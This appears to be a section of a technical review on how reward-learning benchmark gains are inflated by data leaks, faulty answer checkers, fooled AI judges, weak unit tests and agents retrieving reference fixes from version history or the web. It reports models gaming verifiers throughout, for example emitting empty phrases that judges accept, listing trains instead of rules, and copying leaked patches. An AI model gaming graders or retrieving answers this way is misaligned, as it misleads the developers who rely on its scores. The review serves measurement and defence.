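Leaks in the RL data present a different problem. GRPO does not train the model to reproduce a given solution, so there is no reason to expect one to become unusually probable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look for signs that the model has settled on one way of solving a problem. Their method, Self-Critique, uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each token:

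H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, H is about 0.06. If two tokens have 50% each, H is about 0.69.

Self-Critique first has the model answer the problem, always choosing the most probable token. It then shows the model this answer and asks it to solve the problem in a different way. The score is the cosine similarity between the entropies along the two responses, reduced if the responses differ in length. A high score means that the second response followed a similar pattern to the first, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that the model was trained on the problem during RL.

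They tested this by adding half of the problems from each AIME contest to an RL dataset and keeping the other half out. They also used two kinds of generated logic puzzle, which no model could have seen in pretraining. The average AUROC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best earlier method. The AIME results are imprecise because each compares only about 15 leaked problems with 15 clean ones. For Qwen on AIME 2025, the AUROC was 0.72, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90.

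Self-Critique needs token probabilities but not the model's parameters. Its AIME 2025 result stayed at 0.70 with only the three most probable tokens at each step, so it could be used with the many commercial interfaces that return probabilities for only a few tokens. But memorisation from pretraining can obscure the signal. On GSM8K, the method worked better when Tao and colleagues restricted it to problems with weaker signs of pretraining exposure, so it may be least reliable on the old public tests that developers use most.

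In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examine the model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while reading a problem. They write several problems similar to the original, remove a key piece of information from every problem, including the original, and record how far the representations move. If the original's representation moves by 12 units and the others move by 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the original scores (12 − 8)/2 = 2. A high score suggests that the model relies unusually heavily on the original's exact details. LaRA also measures whether the representations move in the same direction and how much they vary when the wording changes. It then compares all three measures with those for known clean problems and averages them over the layers.

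Gwak and colleagues tested LaRA on three released RL-trained models, using 30 problems from each model's RL data and 30 from AIME 2026. The last column gives the share of training problems LaRA caught when set to flag 5% of clean ones.

| Model | Self-Critique (AUROC) | LaRA (AUROC) | Caught by LaRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.70 | 0.63 | 19 |
| LIMR | 0.44 | 0.80 | 46 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.42 | 0.54 | 4 |

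With samples this small, only LaRA's result on LIMR is clearly better than guessing. Self-Critique did well on Eurus but scored below 0.5 on the other two models, so its performance in its developers' tests did not carry over reliably.

The results are also hard to interpret because all the clean problems come from one contest and the training problems come from elsewhere. A detector could therefore score well by picking up a difference in style. The Min-K% detector had an AUROC of 0.26 on LIMR, far below chance, so the probabilities the model assigns to its responses differ between the two groups, but in the opposite direction from what we would expect from memorisation. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both groups from the same contest.

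Even the best of these results could not settle whether a particular problem leaked, but it could reveal that a whole test had. On LIMR, LaRA would flag one or two problems in a clean 30-problem test and about 14 in one that had leaked completely. On the Olmo model, it would flag one or two in either case. LaRA also needs the model's internal states and a set of problems known to be clean, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. If LaRA flags a problem correctly, the model practised that problem during RL, but such practice added little to scores in the experiments so far.

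Supervised leaks inflate scores more, and they are easiest to detect before reinforcement learning begins. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* therefore recommends that developers release intermediate training checkpoints. Outsiders could then run the likelihood detectors on the supervised model, where LiRA reached about 0.89, instead of relying on what remains detectable after RL.

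## Answer checkers and AI judges that misgrade

How much grading errors distort a reported gain depends on how often the grader rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones, and on whether those rates change during training.

### From true accuracy to observed score

Let a be the model's true accuracy, and let the grader again reject a share ρ⁻ of right answers (the false-negative rate) and accept a share ρ⁺ of wrong ones (the false-positive rate). Right answers add a(1 − ρ⁻) to the score and wrong ones add (1 − a)ρ⁺, so the observed score s is on average

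s = a(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − a)ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + J × a, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts both at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

When a grader rejects fewer correct answers, the score rises even if the model does not improve. For example, if a model keeps solving 60% of the problems and the grader never accepts a wrong answer, reducing the grader's false-negative rate from 20% to 2% raises the score from 0.6 × 0.80 = 48% to 0.6 × 0.98 = 58.8%.

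A rising false-positive rate also inflates the measured gain, especially for weak models, because they produce more wrong answers that the grader can accept. An increase from 0% to 10% adds 4 points to the score of a model that is right 60% of the time and 8 points to the score of one that is right 20% of the time.

If the grader's error rates stay constant, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by J. The measured gain is even smaller if the trained model's answers are harder to grade. For example, if there are no false positives but the false negative rate rises from 5% to 14%, a true rise from 40% to 60% is measured as a rise from 38% to 51.6%, which is 13.6 points instead of 20.

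### Mathematics checkers mostly reject right answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of the four sets.

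The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers are hard to match by rule. If the same happens as a model improves during RLVR, the checker will understate its gain. But the model also learns to format its answers as the checker expects, which overstates the gain. The net effect has to be measured for each pair of models.

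Checkers can disagree even on simple rewrites of an answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, altered 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection was a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Two of the four came from the same library, Math-Verify, yet disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. For one of the two, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so better handling of mathematical notation would have helped little.

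The test added stray punctuation more often than real models do, so these percentages are not error rates for real models. About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the two best configurations swapped ranks. The disagreement between configurations is still large, and papers rarely report which one they used.

Xin also found that one checker's false positives depended on the size of the answer. The checker accepted numbers within 0.01% of the reference, so it marked 10,001 as correct when the answer was 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. This can't affect AIME scores, because AIME answers never exceed 999, but it could affect tests with larger answers.

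Right answers are also common among rejected responses in real training data. *TinyV* (2025) looked for them in a large mathematics training set and traced most of them to differences in language, formatting or notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were right. That is a share of rejections, not a false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that were rejected. If the checker had rejected half of all responses and accepted only right ones, the false-negative rate would be about 28%.

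### AI judges often accept wrong answers

An AI judge is a language model that compares a response with the reference answer. It can match "180 minutes" to "three hours", which a simple rule may fail to do, but it can also accept answers that no rule would.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, counted the mistakes a rule-based checker and an AI judge made in grading 500 MATH-500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones, including 0.028672, which equals the reference answer of 448/15625. The judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including one with an empty answer box. On balance, the checker understated the model's accuracy by 10.4 points and the judge overstated it by 17.4.

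These counts are shares of all 500 answers, so they must be converted to error rates before calculating J. If the model's true accuracy is a, the judge's false-negative rate is 0.162/a and its false-positive rate is 0.336/(1 − a). These rates sum to at least 96% for any value of a, so J cannot exceed 0.04, and the judge's verdicts were almost no help in identifying which of these answers were right.

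Training results also depended on whether rules or an AI judge supplied the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six tests rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with the rule-based reward, but only to 29.6% with the judge's. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average fell from 12.6% to 8.7% with the judge's reward.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a more serious weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing stock phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge accepted. They then tested a range of judges with ten responses that had no content, such as a punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase. On a set of general questions, Llama-3-70B accepted these 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4% and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. Larger models were not always harder to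 fool, since the smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9.0%.

Those rates apply to empty responses, and the judges may treat ordinary wrong answers differently, so the rates cannot be used to correct a test score. They matter for training because a model can find such a response and repeat it. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by training new judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost no empty responses and still agreed well with people on ordinary ones, but Gupta and Joshi note that nobody had tested them during reinforcement learning.

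Some AI judges also reject right answers. *VerifyBench* (2025), which tests verifiers against labels from human experts, found that specialised judges were precise but missed right answers in unfamiliar forms. Gupta and Joshi cite one reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Using an AI judge can therefore make a score too high or too low.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

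The effect of verifier errors on training depends on whether the model can influence them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors random if all correct responses are equally likely to be marked wrong and all wrong responses are equally likely to be marked correct. Errors are systematic if they depend on something in the question or the response, such as a keyword. A model can learn to produce a keyword that triggers an error, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

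Random errors weaken the training signal by the same factor J. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right responses and accepts 10% of wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. A right response then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. In a group of eight with three right responses, the mean reward is 0.3625 on average, and a right response averages 0.4375 above it. With a perfect verifier, a right response would be 0.625 above the mean, and 0.7 times 0.625 is 0.4375. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

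As long as J is positive, the average update points in the right direction. In the theory that Gupta and Joshi review, learning stops when J is zero and the model gets worse when J is negative. But they report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in training when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Cai and colleagues found that training with noisy mathematics rewards cut Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 73.9% to 43.9%, while training with clean rewards left it unchanged, so random errors in mathematics rewards can evidently damage other abilities too.

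### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on sums of several decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They added one fault at a time to a perfect verifier, trained two models with a variant of GRPO, and used the perfect verifier to grade the models on 500 new sums. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Verifier fault during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
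|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a word linked to code | 0.6 | 2.0 |

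Within a fixed training budget, random grading errors lowered Qwen's score by 1 to 4 points. OLMo's score fell by 6 points with random false positives and 13 with random false negatives. Systematic false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to make the language detector misclassify its answers.

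Systematic false positives did far more harm. When the verifier accepted nearly right answers, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from and learning stalled. Qwen's final score of 69.2% is a smaller gain than the 20.6% baseline suggests, because the untrained model scored 53.3% when sampled at a lower temperature.

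The two keywords had very different effects because models answered differently when they used each one. The polite word usually introduced ordinary working, so a model could use it and still solve the problem. The other word led models to write code that they couldn't run and then invent its output. Egashira and colleagues predict such outcomes by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would give to the responses containing a pattern. If three responses in a group of eight are right, each right response gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. A pattern found in two right responses and one wrong one then scores (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77)/3 = +0.60, while a pattern found only in wrong responses scores −0.77.

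They calculated this average for many three-token patterns and trained a model on each of about 60 of them. Rewarding a common pattern with a negative average tended to make training collapse. A positive average usually led to a plateau below the clean result. Rare patterns with a negative average tended to disappear before they did any harm.

A verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicts the result. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, although the one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers at first. The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word linked to code, so the fault that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

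Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working. The pattern was the same for a 32-billion-parameter model and across three random seeds. However, the experiments used simple sums and verifiers with deliberately planted faults, and real verifiers can have several faults at once.

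### When the training score and the true score part

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that a verifier for logic puzzles had an error that models could learn to exploit. Each puzzle describes several trains, including which ones travel east, and the model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a plain list of the eastbound trains also passed. To detect such lists, the team wrote a stricter verifier that renames the trains before applying the rule, so that a general rule still works but a list of names fails.

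A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained twice, once with a looser verifier supplying the reward and once with a stricter one, and both verifiers scored both runs. In the run rewarded by the looser verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The looser verifier's score then kept rising while the stricter one's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. A team that used only the looser verifier would have reported the later rise as progress. When the stricter verifier supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

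This is good evidence that the verifier caused the gap, although it comes from one model and one run per verifier. Helff and colleagues also tested released models. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano solved 3% by the stricter standard and took the shortcut on 184 others, so the looser verifier would have scored it at about 77%. The larger GPT-5 took the shortcut on only one of those puzzles. Models that the team believed were trained without RLVR never took it, but they differ from the others in many other ways.

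Huang and colleagues saw a similar split in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and an AI judge that reviewed the answers the checker rejected. With an ordinary small model as the judge, average accuracy on six tests peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rule-based checker alone. A judge of the same size, fine-tuned to grade more accurately, made fewer mistakes on a fixed set of responses, but accuracy in training with it peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the reward from this judge jumped while the scores GPT-4o separately gave the same model fell. The model had learned to write single symbols or meaningless text that the judge accepted.

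Accuracy on a fixed set of responses did not reveal this weakness, because the set contained few responses of the kind the model later learned to write. A different judge, which gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout training.

Such an exploit inflates a published gain if the final test uses the same faulty grading program as training. If the test's grader is sound, the score stalls or falls instead, as it did on the benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used. A rising training reward alone is therefore not evidence of improvement.

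### "Good enough" and "destructive"

In 2026, Plesner and co-authors concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang concluded that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi attribute the apparent contradiction to the different kinds of error the two teams studied.

In a programming task, Plesner's team mostly flipped rewards at random. When they flipped every reward in up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean result. Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Accuracy over five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

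Random flips do not favor any particular answer, so their effects tend to cancel over many responses. A wrong reference answer, however, rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it. Zhu and Kang took the wrong answers from the model's own output, so the model was likely to make those mistakes often. Still, each wrong reference rewards a mistake on only one problem, so it does less harm than a keyword that works on every problem.

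This explanation accounts for most of the disagreement, but "good enough" needs qualifying even for random errors. When Plesner's team flipped 10% of individual rewards, instead of whole groups, scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When they replaced the artificial errors with a real 4-billion-parameter verifier, the best reward reached only 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one. "Destructive" is also a strong word for a loss of under 10 points with every reference replaced, especially since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong replacements turned out to be right. The two teams also used different tasks and models, so the kind of error may not explain the whole difference.

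### Checking the grader

The program that grades the final test should differ from the one that supplied the training rewards and have different weaknesses. Otherwise, any grading error the model has learned to trigger will also raise its test score. Two configurations of one library may share the same faults, and different AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

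People should then read the responses on which the two graders disagree. This takes less work than checking everything, but it misses errors that both graders make, including those caused by a wrong reference answer. Reading a random sample of the responses on which they agree can catch some of these errors. Developers can also use human review to choose a checker before training, as the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes. The Skywork team examined several mathematics checkers by hand, dropped two, and compared the rest on real model responses.

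Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Cai and colleagues estimate false negatives continuously by sending a random 10% of rejected responses to a small AI judge. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, and the judge reviews 60 of the 600 rejected ones and overturns six. Scaling up from the 10% sample gives an estimated 60 false negatives, so the estimated false-negative rate is 60/(60 + 400), or about 13%.

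The estimate assumes that everything the checker accepted was right and that the judge overturns only mistakes. The second assumption is doubtful. When Cai and colleagues simply added a reward for each overturned response, three of four models had lower average scores than with the rule-based reward alone. Human reviewers should therefore check some of the overturned responses, and a sample of the accepted ones to estimate false positives.

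Once both error rates are known, a score can be corrected by solving the formula for a: a = (s − ρ⁺)/J. In the example at the start of this section, 48%/0.80 and 58.8%/0.98 both give 60%, so the false gain disappears. The accuracy of the correction depends on the audit used to estimate the error rates. If reviewers estimate a 20% false-negative rate from 100 right answers, the standard error of that estimate is 4 points, and the corrected starting score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. With 400 right answers, that uncertainty falls to about 1.5 points.

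## Weak unit tests and reachable answers in code and web tasks

Unit tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs, whereas mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. A unit test runs a program on a few chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a program that fails on other inputs can still pass. Tasks that give the model a code repository or a web browser are also prone to answer leakage, because the model may be able to find the solution there.

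### Tests that accept wrong programs

In 2023, the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, which lowered pass@k by up to 28.9%, as Gupta and Joshi recount. It also found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

Developers now rely more on benchmarks built from real software projects. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the project's code from before the fix, along with the bug report, and has to write a patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the grader ran only the test files that the original developers changed in their fix. A patch could therefore break something that other test files cover and still pass.

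In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 try, for 49 of the tasks, to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each successful patch and the reference fix on further inputs, and counted a task only if the two behaved differently. Eleven tasks (22.4%) accepted a wrong patch. The first version of the paper reported 14 tasks (28.6%), but in three of them only the correct fix had passed.

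With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs, so it depends on the attacker as well as the tests. This attacker also saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, the rate was 32.0%. Some patches that differ from the reference may also be legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the 57.8% to 21.8%.

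Those attackers had instructions to cheat, but ordinary submissions can also pass with wrong code, and estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that passed (0.9%), but he counted a patch as wrong only if running it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three AI reviews agreed. He cites another audit of DeepSWE that used a different rule and refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined.

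Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu's team inspected its new tests before the main evaluation, found 53 tasks with tests that depended on details of the reference fix, and revised or removed those tests. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark.

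Wrong patches also reach training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train an open coding agent. An AI review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. In a second public training set, the figure was 5.4%.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether training on weak tests makes a model worse. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for success before seeing the results. The experiment used MBPP, which has about three tests per task, and the extended version from EvalPlus, which adds about 105 per task.

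Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests for the reward, and five others with the same tasks, seeds and settings used only the extra tests. Zhang then graded all the models with extra tests on 292 tasks they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher in the runs with the original tests, about 59% against 50%. But on the held-out tasks, the models trained on the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the result is well within that limit. Both sets of models improved on their starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval.

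False positives account for the extra training reward. About 15% of the responses that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. When Zhang counted only the responses that passed both, the rate was 50.0%, almost the same as in the other runs. But some of the extra tests are faulty, so a program that fails one is not always wrong. Zhang's audit of all 2,821 false positives confirmed that 47.57% contained wrong code (interval 36% to 61%).

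Zhang's models did not learn to exploit the weak tests, unlike the models that Egashira and colleagues trained with planted errors. The share of false positives was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could explain. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same kinds of wrong output. Each error belonged to a single task, and the 55 confirmed wrong programs in the task with the most persistent errors were all different, so training had no single pattern to reinforce. GRPO also gives equal credit to right and wrong programs that pass, so it does not favour the wrong ones unless every passing response in a group is wrong. That was the case in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing response.

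Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, gave similar results. The share of false positives did not grow when Zhang trained them for 800 steps, but this longer test was sensitive enough to be convincing only for the DeepSeek model. On held-out tasks with weak original tests, the Qwen models trained on those tests finished 1.6 points behind, which hints at local damage, but the DeepSeek models showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so larger models on longer tasks could still learn to exploit weak tests.

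A training curve can therefore greatly overstate the pass rate while only slightly overstating the improvement. If 15% of passes are false throughout, a rise from 50% to 60% contains only 1.5 points of false improvement. The error is larger when developers mix graders. A developer who scored the starting model with strict tests but took the final score from a training curve based on weak tests would add the whole excess, about 8 points in this experiment, to the reported gain. For the same reason, developers cannot use training reward to rank two runs that used different tests. Training reward also comes from tasks the model is practising on, so Zhang recommends measuring progress on tasks outside the training set.

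### Finding the fix instead of writing it

In a task built from a real project, someone has already fixed the bug. The environment may include the project's version history, which may contain code changes made after the point where the task begins, including the fix. The fix may also be in an installed or compiled copy of the project, or on the web. Sometimes the issue text itself proposes a solution, and isolating the environment cannot remove it because the text is part of the task.

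*One to More, More to One* (2026) distinguishes such solution leakage from exploiting the verifier, which earns a reward for a wrong solution. A leaked solution may be correct, so better tests will not catch it, but the score no longer measures whether the model can fix the bug on its own.

Models do look up answers that they can reach. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that before defences were added, agents read the version history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The auditor classified 63% of the model's successful attempts as having retrieved the fix, mostly from the web.

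Evaluators have rerun models with less access to see how much these routes add to scores. Jain removed the version history and blocked most of the internet. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed the later version history.

| Test | Model | Open (%) | Restricted (%) | Drop (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 | Jain |
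| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 | Jain |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | 6.9 | Gupta and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | Jain |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 | Jain |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | Jain |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing only the later history. None scored higher afterwards, and the largest drop in this comparison was 8.0 points, for Claude Opus 4.7.

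Models sometimes retrieve fixes for tasks they could solve themselves. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a retrieved fix, those successes make up about 55 points of its 87.1% score. The score fell by only 14.1 points without internet access, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks itself. This drop may itself overstate the effect of leakage, because blocking the internet also prevents legitimate uses, such as reading documentation.

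Gupta and colleagues measured a drop of 6.9 points for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, while Jain measured a drop of less than one point. The prompts may explain the difference. Jain found that models tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping, and the prompts that Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models encouraged them to use their tools 50 times or more. A drop measured with one prompt therefore can't reliably be used to correct scores obtained with another.

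### Benchmark answers on the web

An agent that can browse the web may find a copy of the test online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) checked the logs of three Perplexity search agents for copies of test questions on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets. The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA and 2% to 4% for GPQA. In some transcripts, the agent replaced its own answer with the one in the dataset.

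Questions with leaked copies may be easier or harder than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this would change the whole HLE score by at most about half a point (0.034 × 15). But copies also exist on other sites. Limiting the search to pages from before each test's release also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, although this can remove useful pages unrelated to the test.

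Older tests have had more time to spread. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six medical tests. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams. On most of these questions its accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 87.3% on the whole test.

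Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for this figure is weak. The figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 HLE questions in their medical set (24.8%) and on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark-related pages (20.8%). The standard error on 77 questions is about 4.6 points, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. On MedQA, accuracy was higher on the questions without such pages than on the full set.

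Search can also distort a measured gain when only the trained model can use it. On the medical HLE questions, Tongyi's base model scored 12.75% without search and the trained agent scored 24.83% with it, an apparent gain of 12.1 points. Without search, the trained agent scored 15.44%, 2.7 points above the base model. The other 9.4 points came from web access, including an unknown share from leaked answers.

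### Inflated levels and inflated gains

A drop after access is removed shows that the model's score was too high, but leakage inflates a gain from RLVR only if it helps the trained model more than the starting model. To find out, evaluators need to test both models in the open environment and in the restricted one:

inflation of the gain = (open − restricted)_after − (open − restricted)_before

In Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the open environment but only 6.0 points higher in the restricted one. The open environment inflated the gain by 8.9 points, well over half of the total. This is good evidence that a newer model can exploit a fault more than an older one. However, the two models differ in much more than RLVR, and Jain found no similar increase in GPT models.

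The most direct evidence about RLVR comes from the AI company Poolside. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar jump on any other benchmark. The team found that the agent was searching the version history for the reference solution. The timing strongly suggests that training had made the agent use this leak more. The size of the false gain is uncertain because the article does not give the model's score in a repaired environment, either before or after the jump.

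We would expect this if the training environments also contain leaks. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training another agent, reports that the model copied existing solutions during both training and evaluation. When a copied fix passes the tests, GRPO rewards the search that found it. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also warns that training can reinforce this behaviour and raise scores without improving performance. Searching for an existing fix works on many tasks, unlike the task-specific errors in Zhang's experiment.

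### Repairs, isolation and transcript review

Benchmark maintainers have responded partly by repairing or removing faulty tasks. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks for version 2. He then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that 23 still accepted a wrong solution. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed problems in about 30% of the tasks in version 2.0, but not the four cases Rajan found in which a wrong solution passed.

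Language models can easily write new tests, but those tests need checking. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of 105 such tests rejected the reference fix. When an AI judge decided that a new test had blocked a wrong patch, it was mistaken in 30 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running the code. Repairs can still be efficient when the faults are concentrated in a few tasks. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks produced about half of the false positives, and sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model was a good way to predict which tasks these would be.

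To prevent leakage, the SWE-bench maintainers stripped later history from their environments, and many developers now do the same for training. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that blocking only the history or only web search is not enough, since both lead to the same fix. Jain's restricted environment therefore starts each task with a fresh history and allows connections only to approved package registries. The MiMo developers also have a separate agent search each prepared environment for remaining leaks.

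Full isolation is not always possible. Some tasks require downloading files, and looking up how others solved a related problem is an ordinary part of programming. Adams and colleagues added an instruction not to copy existing solutions, which reduced copying but did not stop it. They argue that the instruction is still useful because it makes clear what counts as cheating.

Transcript review can catch what isolation misses. In one case from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), an AI reviewer noticed that an agent had read the later fix and reproduced it, including the explanatory comments. A human reviewer gave the transcript the same grade. But Adams and colleagues caution that AI judges built to detect known shortcuts will miss new ones, so people need to keep reading samples. Angulo and colleagues add that whether a model finds answers during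 a test depends on the particular run. A benchmark's maintainers cannot certify in advance that this won't happen, so whoever reports the score has to document what the model could access.

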